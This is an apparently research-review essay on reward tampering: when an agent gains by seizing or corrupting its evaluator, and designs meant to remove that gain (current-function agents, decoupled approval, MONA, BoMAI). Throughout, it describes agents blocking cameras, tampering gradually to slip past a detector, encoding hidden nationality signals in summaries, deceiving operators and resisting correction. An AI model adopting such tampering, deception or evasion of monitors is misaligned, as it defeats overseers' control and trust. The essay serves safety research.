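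Every reward so far has matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera's image. The agent therefore has two hypotheses about what its reward depends on, and they make the same predictions until the two numbers differ. The agent can make them differ by putting a piece of paper between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the agent has written 1 on the paper, it receives a reward of 1, drops the hypothesis about the box, and from then on tries to control what the camera sees.

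Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to distinguish a message from what it is about. People send a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent must work out what. The agent may conclude that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

The argument assumes that the agent can form hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people can, that it does not start with a strong conviction in favour of the box, and that it recognises the value of an experiment and will run one when doing so puts little reward at risk. The Conversation's summary says this "may start to feel like a lot of assumptions" but calls each plausible. The second assumption seems the most open to doubt, because designers might be able to give an agent such a conviction, or training might produce one by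 chance.

Isolation could weaken the assumption that the agent gives up little reward by running the experiment. If the evaluator runs in an enclave and the training program ends the episode at any sign of interference, an experiment could lose the agent a whole episode's reward, and it may never run one. But an agent that has read about how computers store and transmit scores would not need the experiment. Everitt and colleagues observe that people can see how such exploits would increase reward, and say they know of no principled reason why an advanced learning system could not see it too.

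*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* also says, in the same footnote that warns of hijacked reward functions, that today's reinforcement learners may be unable to become superintelligent, because they do not model themselves and so cannot protect or improve their own hardware. That would limit how far a score-seeking agent could go after taking control. It might not prevent the break-in, since an agent can find a writable file without a model of itself. The limit would also be temporary if Omohundro is right that goal-seeking systems acquire self-models as they advance.

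The remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss all change the agent. One is myopia, in which the agent counts only reward in the near future, and another is imitation learning, in which it copies human behaviour. In quantilization, the agent picks at random from a set of good plans instead of always taking the best one. They also discuss risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers people's goals from what they do. They have serious concerns about all of these remedies.

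### The decision rule

The remaining premise, about price and value, is easiest to examine with numbers. Let *h* be the score the agent expects from honest work, *m* the score it expects if it gains control of the evaluator, and *f* the score it expects after a failed attempt. An attempt costs *c*, in time or lost work, and succeeds with probability *p*. Tampering pays when

*pm* + (1 − *p*)*f* − *c* > *h*.

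As long as *m* is larger than *f*, this is the same as

*p* > (*h* + *c* − *f*) / (*m* − *f*).

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that controls the evaluator gets a perfect score, and trying to take control reduces its payoff by 0.05. The smallest chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile then depends on the score the agent expects from honest work and on what happens if the attempt fails.

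| Situation | *h* | *f* | Tampering pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good honest prospects, failure brings a score of zero | 0.7 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Good honest prospects, overseers notice half of all failures | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Good honest prospects, failure goes unnoticed | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| No honest prospects, failure brings a score of zero | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| No honest prospects, failure brings a score of −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.525 |

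Isolation lowers *p* and raises *c*. It can also lower *f* if the barrier has alarms and the training program penalises an agent that sets them off. It doesn't change *m*, because a perfect score is worth the same with or without the barrier, or *h*, which depends on the task. The critics are therefore right that a barrier doesn't change what control is worth. But the agent's decision depends on all five quantities, so a barrier can still change what the agent does.

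An agent's incentive to tamper depends heavily on the score it expects from honest work. An agent that expects 0.7 needs a 75% chance of success to justify tampering if failure would leave it with nothing. An agent given an impossible task, such as passing a set of tests that contradict each other, has no score to lose and needs only a little over 5%. If attempts also have no downside, any chance is enough. Developers could therefore reduce tampering by removing broken tasks, which requires no security engineering, or by penalizing failed attempts, which works even on an agent that cannot score honestly.

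Detecting failed attempts to breach the barrier matters almost as much as the barrier's strength. If a failed attempt goes unnoticed, the agent loses only the effort it put in and can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

The rule assumes an agent that cares only about its average reward, regardless of risk. It also uses the agent's own estimate of *p*. If that estimate is wrong, the agent may attack a barrier that holds or leave a weak one alone. The rule is useful even for a learner that never calculates anything. If the agent tries tampering and its attempts earn more on average than honest work, the training algorithm will tend to reinforce them.

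### When control is worth more than one good score

The table assumes that a perfect score is 1. An agent that controls its evaluator might be able to award itself much more. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that reads its reward function from an input terminal and applies whatever function it finds there. It chooses an action that brings a huge reward through the terminal over an ordinary action. The paper extends the example to an agent that would have to fight people for control of the terminal. This agent would start the fight even if it expected only a 1% chance of winning, because the reward for winning would be so large.

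The decision rule leads to the same conclusion. If *m* is 1,000 instead of 1, with *h* at 0.7, *f* at zero and *c* at 0.05, tampering is the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.075%. Hardly any engineer would promise to keep *p* below that. A cap on the score would bring the threshold back to 75%, as long as the agent could not remove the cap.

A cap on each score does not limit how long the agent can go on collecting. Suppose people plan to retire an agent after ten episodes, in which honest work would earn it 7 points in total. If control of the evaluator would also let it avoid retirement and collect a perfect score of 1 point in each of 1,000 episodes, tampering has the higher expected score once its chance of success exceeds 0.7%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that the mere possibility of tampering in the future would give the agent reasons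 to preserve itself and to deceive people until it could tamper safely. The paper adds that the later reward might be so large that the agent would ignore reward in the meantime, except to avoid suspicion.

Cohen and Hutter go further, arguing that once an agent controls the camera, it can always make its reward a little more certain by guarding the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and people. More energy always helps, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. According to The Conversation's account, this requires two more assumptions: that an agent could gain that much power, and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat people in a direct contest. The argument also requires an agent that values rewards far into the future.

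A barrier is much more useful when the agent cares only about the near term. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes a design named BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence", whose safety argument depends partly on the computer's physical surroundings. The agent cares only about reward in the current episode, so power outside the box is of no use to it if it cannot affect the outside world and collect the benefits before the episode ends. It would still have reason to target anyone inside the box, because deceiving the person who gives the reward could increase its reward within the episode.

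### Barriers as a second line of defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose objections to inaccessible reward functions appeared in Yampolskiy's survey, has a more basic complaint that if an agent is searching for a way past a barrier, its designers have already made a mistake. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states the resulting design rule, which is that people and an advanced AI system should never come into conflict by design. Everything that happens inside the machine results from code people chose to run, so they should not run a search for ways to hurt people and then try to ensure it finds nothing.

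Part of the objection is that designers who rely on a barrier have to anticipate every kind of strategy the agent might consider. Arbital gives the example of a computer with no network connection that produces mobile-phone signals by accessing its memory in a particular pattern. Designers can defend against that strategy because people have already thought of it, but the agent might find one that nobody has thought of. Even if a barrier had no holes, its designers would find it hard to be confident of that.

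The principle allows barriers. Nuclear power plants have containment shells although nobody intends the core to melt down, and Arbital recommends disconnecting an AI system under development from the internet even when its designers believe it is safe. If the system did try to escape, the designers should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions had failed. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* ranks the measures by preference. Designers can direct an agent, so that it wants the right outcome, or limit it, so that it does not think or act in areas where its goals are unreliable. Opposing it with physical barriers is a "fallback second line of defense".

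Yudkowsky (2017), in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, argued that before designers add a dozen layers of shielding and 15 metres of concrete to a box, they should ask how to build an agent that has no motive to affect anything outside it. The corresponding question for an evaluation program is how to build an agent that would leave it alone even with permission to edit it. He did not think the agent had to be enthusiastic about the box. An enthusiastic agent might build a superintelligence outside the box to keep itself inside. Indifference is usually a safer aim, but an indifferent agent that rewrites its own code may leave out a safety measure that is part of that code.

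The principle gives designers a goal but no method for reaching it. According to Arbital, attempts to make an agent accept an off-switch tend to create new problems. If designers add a term to the utility function that makes the agent want the switch to exist, it may still want nobody to press it. If they make it want people to press the switch only when those people wish to, it may try to influence what they wish. The page describes the general problem as open. Until it is solved, developers who train agents cannot be sure that the unwanted search isn't running, and the barrier, as the second line of defence, may be the only one they can inspect. That is a reason to build the barrier well, but it doesn't make the barrier a substitute for a better agent.

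### A reward button behind good security

An agent that wants its reward can be useful as long as it cannot seize that reward. Suppose developers connect an agent's reward to a physical button and press it a few times, until the agent wants them to press it again. They could then ask the agent to earn a billion dollars lawfully, and promise to press the button a year later if lawyers and accountants find nothing wrong. They would not need to understand how it did the work. The year's delay would give the police or the public time to uncover problems that the accountants missed.

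In the decision rule's terms, the agent has a good chance of being rewarded for honest work and a poor chance of stealing the button. It doesn't have to care about anyone's welfare, but it must believe the promise, and it must not yet be able to manipulate the person with the button, threaten that person's family, or send out a copy of itself to gather resources. An agent that could earn a billion dollars on its own might well be able to do some of these things, so a more modest task, such as writing a successful app, would be a safer example.

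Developers could also use the time that security gives them. They might ask the agent for a reliable way to give AI systems better goals, and press the button if they like the answer. But a proposal can convince them and still be wrong. Specialists disagree about which proposals would work, and an outsider can hardly tell who is right. Two copies of the agent could debate, one presenting a plan and the other attacking it, and the developers could press the button for the more convincing copy. Both copies, however, would benefit from taking over the buttons, and they might cooperate to do so. Solving the problem and explaining the solution to people could easily be harder than talking someone into connecting the agent to the internet.

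The bargain fails as agents become more capable, because an agent that can take the button by force, or brainwash the person who presses it, no longer needs to do the work. It would also have a reason to get rid of anyone who might take the button back. Better locks, or a rule that several people must approve each press, would delay this but not prevent it, which makes the reward button a terrible plan over the long run. Critics make much the same case against isolation, arguing that security can hold for a while but the agent will still have its motive when the security fails.

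### Can a barrier be strong enough?

Proponents of isolation can reply that a barrier only has to keep *p* below the threshold for the agents that people actually build, not for every possible agent. Banks make robbery a bad bet for nearly everyone who might try it, without eliminating the desire for money, and they accept some losses. If an agent needs a 75% chance of success before tampering is worthwhile, a barrier that stops half of all attempts is enough to deter it.

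The reply is sound for an agent that is likely to do well honestly and has a limited score and a short horizon, provided that its overseers notice failed attempts. Greater capability doesn't always weaken the reply, because a better agent also has a higher honest score on a fixed task. If *h* rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and failure still brings zero, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.95. In practice, though, developers tend to give better agents harder tasks, which lowers their honest prospects again while their skill at breaking in continues to grow.

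The barrier also has to hold on the worst task in the collection, not just the average one. A training run may include thousands of tasks, a few of which may be impossible. For those, the threshold could be 5% or lower, and one success might be enough for training to reinforce the method and carry it over to other tasks.

Developers can use tests to estimate an agent's chance of breaching a barrier. If 59 independent attempts all fail, they can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.7%, the threshold for the agent facing retirement, would take more than 400 failures in a row. Such tests are feasible, but they are informative only if the agent is really trying, and an agent with a long horizon has a reason to hold back when it suspects a test. They also measure the real chance of success, whereas an agent decides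 whether to attack based on its own estimate.

An agent may also wait until it is more capable before tampering. If it sees a 2% chance of success today and expects 80% after its next upgrade, it does best to work honestly until then, provided it cares about scores that far ahead and expects its goals to survive the upgrade. Its record would look the same as that of an agent with no interest in tampering. Developers would have to repeat their tests for each new model and each time rely on the barrier having improved at least as fast as the agent. If they could instead make control of the evaluator worth no more to the agent than honest work, they would not need to estimate *p*.

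## The case for removing the gain from tampering

Several designs try to ensure that an agent gains nothing by controlling its evaluator. Some change what the agent optimises, and others change how training credits its actions.

### Judging plans by the present function

In a simpler version of the diamond grid, each diamond in the goal area scores 1 and rocks score 0. The agent can bring 10 diamonds into the goal area (plan A), or rewrite the scoring function so that each rock scores 1,000 and then push one rock into the goal area (plan B). An agent that maximises its future score expects 10 from plan A and 1,000 from plan B, so it chooses B. A current-function agent predicts the same events but rates them with the function it has when it chooses. That function gives 10 for the diamonds and 0 for the rock, so the agent chooses A, even if it knows that the rewritten function would return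 1,000 for plan B.

Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, and θₜ the setting of the scoring function at that time. A score-maximiser choosing at time *k* adds up R(*s*ₜ; θₜ) over the future, scoring each state with the function in place when that state occurs, whereas a current-function agent adds up R(*s*ₜ; θₖ), scoring every state with the function in place at time *k*. Everitt and colleagues trace the current-function idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it in 2007 for his "Gödel machines", hypothetical programs that can change any part of their own code, including their reward function. The observation-utility maximizers in "Embedded Agency" follow the same principle.

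This agent would not edit its function even with full permission, because editing takes time that it could spend on diamonds. However, the design does not stop input tampering if the function rates camera images rather than the diamonds.

### When the present function is wrong

Now suppose the function mistakenly gives 1 for each rock and nothing for diamonds. A user stands on the short route to the goal area and will correct the function if the agent passes. The agent has time to collect 10 objects by the short route, but only 8 if it detours around the user.

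Its choice depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it takes into account that the correction would make it collect diamonds, it predicts no rocks from the short route and 8 from the detour, so it avoids the user for the same reason that it rejected plan B. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "TI-considering". TI stands for time inconsistency, which means changing plans after a change of objective.

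The "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its current function will never change. It expects 10 rocks from the short route and 8 from the detour, so it takes the short route past the user, receives the correction and ends up collecting diamonds. In the paper's own grid, the TI-considering agent likewise avoids the user and gathers rocks, while the TI-ignoring agent gathers diamonds.

The TI-ignoring agent accepts correction only because it plans using a false prediction about itself. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* turns this kind of deliberate error into a general method. The agents it describes work out the best action in an altered model of the world, then take that action in the real one. For the agent with the input terminal, planning in the altered model suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate how people improve its reward function.

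Indifference to correction has drawbacks too. A TI-ignoring agent does not seek out the user, and it would have kept collecting rocks if the short route had run elsewhere. It also does not defend a correct function against accidents or intruders, so its developers would still want a barrier to keep other people out. According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function or to let the user change it.

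Both designs also assume that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read the function, the agent may have a reason to rewrite it, for example to convince them that it will cooperate. A TI-considering agent might also change its function because the user's reaction would reveal useful information.

Another approach is to give the agent an incentive to seek correction. Everitt and colleagues describe a "direct learning" agent that treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed, intended function. In the grid, it visits the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy. But the agent never observes the intended function, so its designers have to specify how corrections relate to intentions, and a mistake in that specification could lead it to dismiss a valid correction. The incentive to gather information could also lead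 an agent to interrogate people by force, since it could learn a good deal about their preferences that way.

### Reward as evidence about the goal

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) applied the idea of learning the goal to ordinary numerical rewards. Their agent starts with a list of candidate utility functions and a probability for each. When it reaches a state and receives a reward, it rules out the candidates that would have given that state a different number. It tries to maximise the true utility function and uses the reward only to help identify it.

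This change needs a further constraint. Everitt and Hutter prove that without one, the agent values every action exactly as a score-maximiser would, because it can manufacture evidence for a goal that is easy to satisfy. In their chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to the correct utility function, which values losing at −1, and 1/3 to a mistaken one, which values losing at +1. Both functions value the neutral position at 0. The agent can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to always report 1. Only the mistaken function fits a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent would become certain that losing was its goal and would value the plan at 1.

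The constraint compares two predictions about any state *s* that an action might lead to. B(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the sensor will report reward *r* there. C(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the state's true utility is *r*, given the agent's current beliefs about the candidates. The agent may take an action only if B and C agree for every reward and every state that could result. The constraint rules out the plan to lose with a fixed sensor, because the sensor would report 1 with 100% probability, but the probability that losing is really worth 1 is only 1/3.

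Among the actions that remain, the value of an action *a* reduces to

V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) C(*u*) *u*(*s*),

where the sum runs over states *s* and candidate functions *u*. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from rewards it actually receives. It just can't choose an action because that action will predictably push its beliefs in one direction. Nor do its designers have to list all the ways in which it might tamper.

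Everitt and Hutter tried this in a toy program with 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. A standard reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent's permitted actions led only to states with a working sensor.

The proof covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and it requires B and C to agree whenever the sensor works. In the toy program, the researchers derived C from two states they knew were undamaged. They leave open how to obtain matching beliefs for a realistic agent and how much a small mismatch would matter. The result removes only the incentive to tamper, so an agent could still damage its sensor by accident. A sensor stuck at 0 would pass the check in the neutral chess position, where 0 is correct.

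### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes the training procedure instead of the agent's beliefs. The agents learn from approval, a supervisor's numerical rating of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. Because the supervisor has already considered those consequences, training needs to maximise only the approval for the current step.

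Even when an agent is trained on a supervisor's approval, an action can improve its own rating by corrupting it if the supervisor gives the rating after the agent acts. Rating every action beforehand would avoid this, but the agent would have to wait for a person at each step. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, the rule that gives each action its probability. It performs one and asks for feedback on the other, and training adjusts the policy only for the action it asked about.

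Suppose an agent currently works half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor rates work at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. With ordinary feedback, the agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so training favours tampering. With decoupled feedback, the agent has tampered half the time whichever action it asks about, so tampering adds an average of 5 to both ratings. The average rating is then 6 for work and 5 for tampering, which preserves the supervisor's one-point preference for work.

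The general proof uses the same cancellation. Let δ(*k*) be the true approval for the queried action *k*, let *c* be the corruption caused by the action performed, and let π be the policy. The expected training update is proportional to

E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] · E[∇log π(*k*)].

The gradient ∇log π(*k*) is the direction in which training would shift the policy's parameters to make *k* more likely. The last term separates into a product because the agent draws its two actions independently. One factor is the average of that gradient over the policy's own choices, which is always zero, so the term vanishes and only the true approval is left.

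The cancellation works only if tampering raises all feedback equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. They call the main exception "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback specifically for questions about themselves. For example, an agent might persuade its supervisor that persuasion is excellent. Suppose tampering in the earlier example adds 10 only to the feedback on questions about tampering, and the agent tampers with probability *q*. Those questions then receive 10*q* on average, compared with 1 for questions about work, so training favours tampering once *q* exceeds 10%. The researchers suspect that their method would still work if such actions were rare enough, but they did not prove it.

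They tested it in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, so an agent can change its feedback by pushing a block. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should pick up the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

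| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

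Q-learning estimates the value of each action, while a policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The agent in the last row had no reason to tamper, so its 6% rate is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from training the agent on approval one step at a time, before decoupling was added. This agent gained nothing by crossing the room to tamper later, and it threw the blocks around only when it came across them on its way to the apples. Decoupling then removed much of the remaining tampering. However, the approval came from a network that had already learned the task with secure access to the true rewards, so the experiment shows what these methods can do with a reliable supervisor but not how to get one.

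The detector caught every episode that contained tampering when it was tested on a standard agent it had not seen in training. But when the researchers trained an agent against it, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

The platform's paper, *REALab* (2020), argues that avoiding tampering in its simulation is no harder than in the real world. It also acknowledges that tampering is less likely in the simulation, because the blocks are less involved in the agent's task than people are in a real agent's work. An assistant that deals with its supervisor all day would usually have an opportunity to tamper.

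### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), applied the same one-step training to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, however far ahead, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward *r*ᴵ and an approval reward *r*ᴬ, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that an overseer recognises as useful in advance.

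One experiment with MONA tests an agent that can block its evaluator's camera. The agent moves around a grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it sees one go in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the lens, it can get both boxes into the hole and earn 2. Blocking the lens earns nothing by itself, but ordinary training credits it with the extra box that comes later, so the agent learns to do it. Under MONA, the agent would gain from blocking the lens only if the overseer approved of it, and the agent learned to push in a single box.

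Two other experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, which the experimenters scored with those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so simple that a poor program could pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better on high-quality tests held back from training.

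In the other, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances more doubtfully. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could have without that information.

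The source of the approval was critical. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion with an actual result. A frozen copy of a model made the decision, and its score served as the approval. The agent learned to signal the nationality to the frozen model, and the hidden message returned. Approval therefore has to rest on whether an action looks sensible beforehand, which means giving up information about outcomes.

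Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to control its present reward and approval. Overwriting the score with a single command or flattering the overseer would benefit it as much as without MONA. In the programming task, the model could still cheat in one step by writing a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer.

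An enclave could help MONA discourage short attacks, which it cannot do alone, by making them take more steps. For example, the agent might need a dozen commands to reach a score stored in the enclave, with only the last bringing any reward. MONA's one-step training would then give the agent no credit for the first eleven unless the overseer approved of them. This works only if each command counts as a separate step, because the whole attack might fit inside a step that covers an hour of unsupervised work.

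### A room that ends the episode

BoMAI, the boxed agent of *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, is designed to combine a barrier with a short horizon. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. If the operator opens the door after step 40 of a 100-step episode, the agent loses any reward it might have received in the other 60 steps.

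An agent that counts only the current episode's reward therefore has no use for power outside the room. Both the room and the short horizon are needed, because a myopic agent without the room might still get outside help before its episode ended, and a boxed agent with a longer horizon could profit in later episodes from an escape in this one. The zero rewards do give the agent a reason to keep the operator in the room, but a time limit on each episode restricts how much it could gain by doing so.

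The paper identifies a loophole in this reasoning. The agent might trick the operator into starting a process after leaving the room, and that process could eventually change the memory cell where the computer stored the reward. As with the magic box and its camera, if nobody has ever altered the cell, the agent cannot tell from past experience whether its reward is the number the operator typed or the number in the cell.

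The proposed remedy is to make the agent favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. A model allowed ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of 1,024. Simulating the room and the outside world together should take more memory than simulating the room alone, so the penalty should eliminate models in which outside events can affect the episode's reward. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those built for larger environments used more memory.

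The safety argument as a whole rests on several assumptions, and each fails differently.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| No information leaves the room while the door is closed | The agent could recruit outside help in time to raise its reward |
| The agent counts only the current episode's reward | Power gained outside could pay off in later episodes |
| Models in which outside events affect the reward need more memory | The agent might plan to have the stored reward altered after the door opens |
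| The true world is among the models the agent considers | Its predictions might never become accurate, and the proofs no longer apply |
| Nobody has tampered with the computer | The machine might be running some other algorithm |

Even if all of them hold, the theorem shows only that the agent will probably become unambitious eventually, given a severe enough memory penalty. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, offers "only informal claims" about the period before that. It also says that the algorithm is not practical, since the agent would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

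The agent could still deceive the operator to get a higher rating. According to the 2019 paper, people can safely correct this failure by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its last proposal. That is plausible if nothing the operator takes out of the room can do serious harm, but a convincing but faulty design could do harm once somebody builds it.

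### Building these objectives into present systems

A current-function agent needs a model that predicts the future, a function that rates the predictions, and a procedure that compares plans. Designers can then choose which function the procedure uses. A language model trained by reinforcement learning generally lacks these separate parts. Its training adjusts one large network, and nobody can identify which part of it is the current scoring function. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues left it to future work to turn their principles into practical algorithms.

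Uesato and colleagues outline a version that suits learned systems better. Developers would use recorded data to train a model of the world and a model of the reward, then train the agent entirely in a simulation made from the two models. Nothing the agent does in the simulation can affect the real reward program. But the agent would learn to do well in the simulation even where the simulation is wrong. It is also hard to build a good simulation of open-ended work on a computer.

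Developers can get part of the effect with an isolated evaluator. If the training program scores every attempt with a protected copy of the original function, an agent gains nothing by rewriting some other copy. Plan A then brings 10 and plan B brings 0, as they would if the agent judged them by its current function. Isolation can therefore stand in, during training, for the objective that nobody knows how to install. If the protection fails, an agent that really judges plans by its current function would still choose plan A, but one that had merely never been rewarded for plan B might not.

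Decoupled approval and MONA are easier to adopt because they change the training procedure and don't require the agent to have a particular internal structure. But they do require good supervision. The REALab agents trained for about 100 million steps with simulated approval, far more approval than people could supply. A supervisor who judges actions the agent never performed must also imagine their results.

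MONA also limits an agent's performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. An overseer rating moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for 2025 systems and advise developers to improve their monitoring first. They intend it for agents whose plans people can no longer follow and whose mistakes could be much more serious.

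Both methods also change only what training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model might acquire a "character" that leads it to tamper even when the reward doesn't encourage it, and Uesato and colleagues leave open how their agents would generalise to situations outside training.

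## The case that trained agents need not seek the score

MONA and decoupled approval are meant to stop training from encouraging an agent to tamper. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) questioned whether agents trained by reinforcement learning come to want reward at all. If they generally don't, the case against barriers loses its first premise, that the agent plans its actions to raise its score.

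### What a reward does to an agent

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can have only one. He expected trained agents to care mainly about other things, with at most a secondary interest in reward.

His reasoning starts from what the training algorithm does with the number. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, the program changes the agent's parameters after an episode in proportion to

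*r* Σ ∇log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

where *r* is the episode's reward and *a*ₜ is the action the agent took in state *s*ₜ. A high *r* makes those actions more likely in similar situations. The agent need not receive the number at all, and the sum contains no term for an action that it never took. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the number strengthens the computations that led to it and doesn't describe a goal.

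Suppose a person presses a button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. The agent's network is probably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so each press strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and move it to the right place. Later the agent learns that pressing the button changes it. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press buttons and, in time, less inclined to deal with rubbish. An agent that cares about binning rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Like a current-function agent, it judges the future by its present values, though nobody had to design it to do so.

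Training can strengthen an agent's thoughts about reward only if the agent already has them, and in 2022 Turner saw no reason to expect such thoughts early on. One objection is that the agent might have them from the start, and training would then strengthen them. Turner replied that an agent working in a blue room might equally come to care about blue walls.

He also rejected an argument from textbook theorems, which show that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. The theorems assume that the agent explores far more thoroughly than any real agent could, since an agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, everyone would travel across the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug.

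Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward, would seize its reward, but doubts that real training leads towards anything like it. In a note added in 2023, he limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour without giving it a separate model of the world for planning. He expected similar conclusions for many planners, but thought the share of computation an agent used to search through plans while running would matter.

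### A barrier for the formative period

If an agent presses the button by accident early in training, the algorithm will make it more likely to do so again. Turner would therefore keep the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. An enclave suits this purpose well because it only has to withstand an inexperienced agent. By the time the agent is able to break in, it should no longer try to.

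Developers cannot tell when that period is over, because they cannot inspect an agent's values well enough to know whether they have settled. If an agent keeps learning while in use, its values may never settle.

Settled values can also give an agent a new reason to attack the enclave. In Turner's essay, the researcher Quintin Pope remarks that the agent would probably want control of the button to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. Pope classes this as seeking power rather than reward, but an enclave has to withstand the attack whatever the motive. If the agent had learned to value filling bins, and emptied them onto the floor to refill them, it would have a reason to avoid correction, much like the agent that walked around the user in the diamond grid.

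Language models raise a further problem, because they learn from large amounts of text before anyone trains them with rewards. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had not understood the importance of this. A model trained this way already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so the algorithm can strengthen thoughts about it. He also suggested that a model might learn the stereotype that clever AI systems chase reward, and then behave that way. A language model can still know that evaluators exist even if a barrier makes its attempts to reach one fail.

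Turner still predicted that ordinary training alone would not turn a system into a reward optimizer. He said he would count the prediction as wrong if a system chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal.

### Training on an imperfect score

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) considers a company that uses human feedback to train one large network on many kinds of task, from writing software to writing novels. People make mistakes when they rate work, so honesty sometimes conflicts with getting the best rating. When it does, an agent that does whatever gets the best rating outscores an honest one, and training favours it even though nobody intended that.

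Turner thinks arguments from selection would also support false conclusions. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but animals do not set out to spread their genes. If an agent is rewarded only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

That is true while the three coincide, but Cotra's argument concerns the cases in which they differ. Suppose that on 950 of 1,000 tasks the best work receives the best score, and on the other 50 the rater prefers a plausible falsehood. An agent that cares about the work and one that aims for the score would behave differently only on those 50 tasks, and on all of them training favors aiming for the score. Isolating the evaluator does not correct the rater's errors, so a developer could protect the program perfectly and still train an agent to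 aim for its output.

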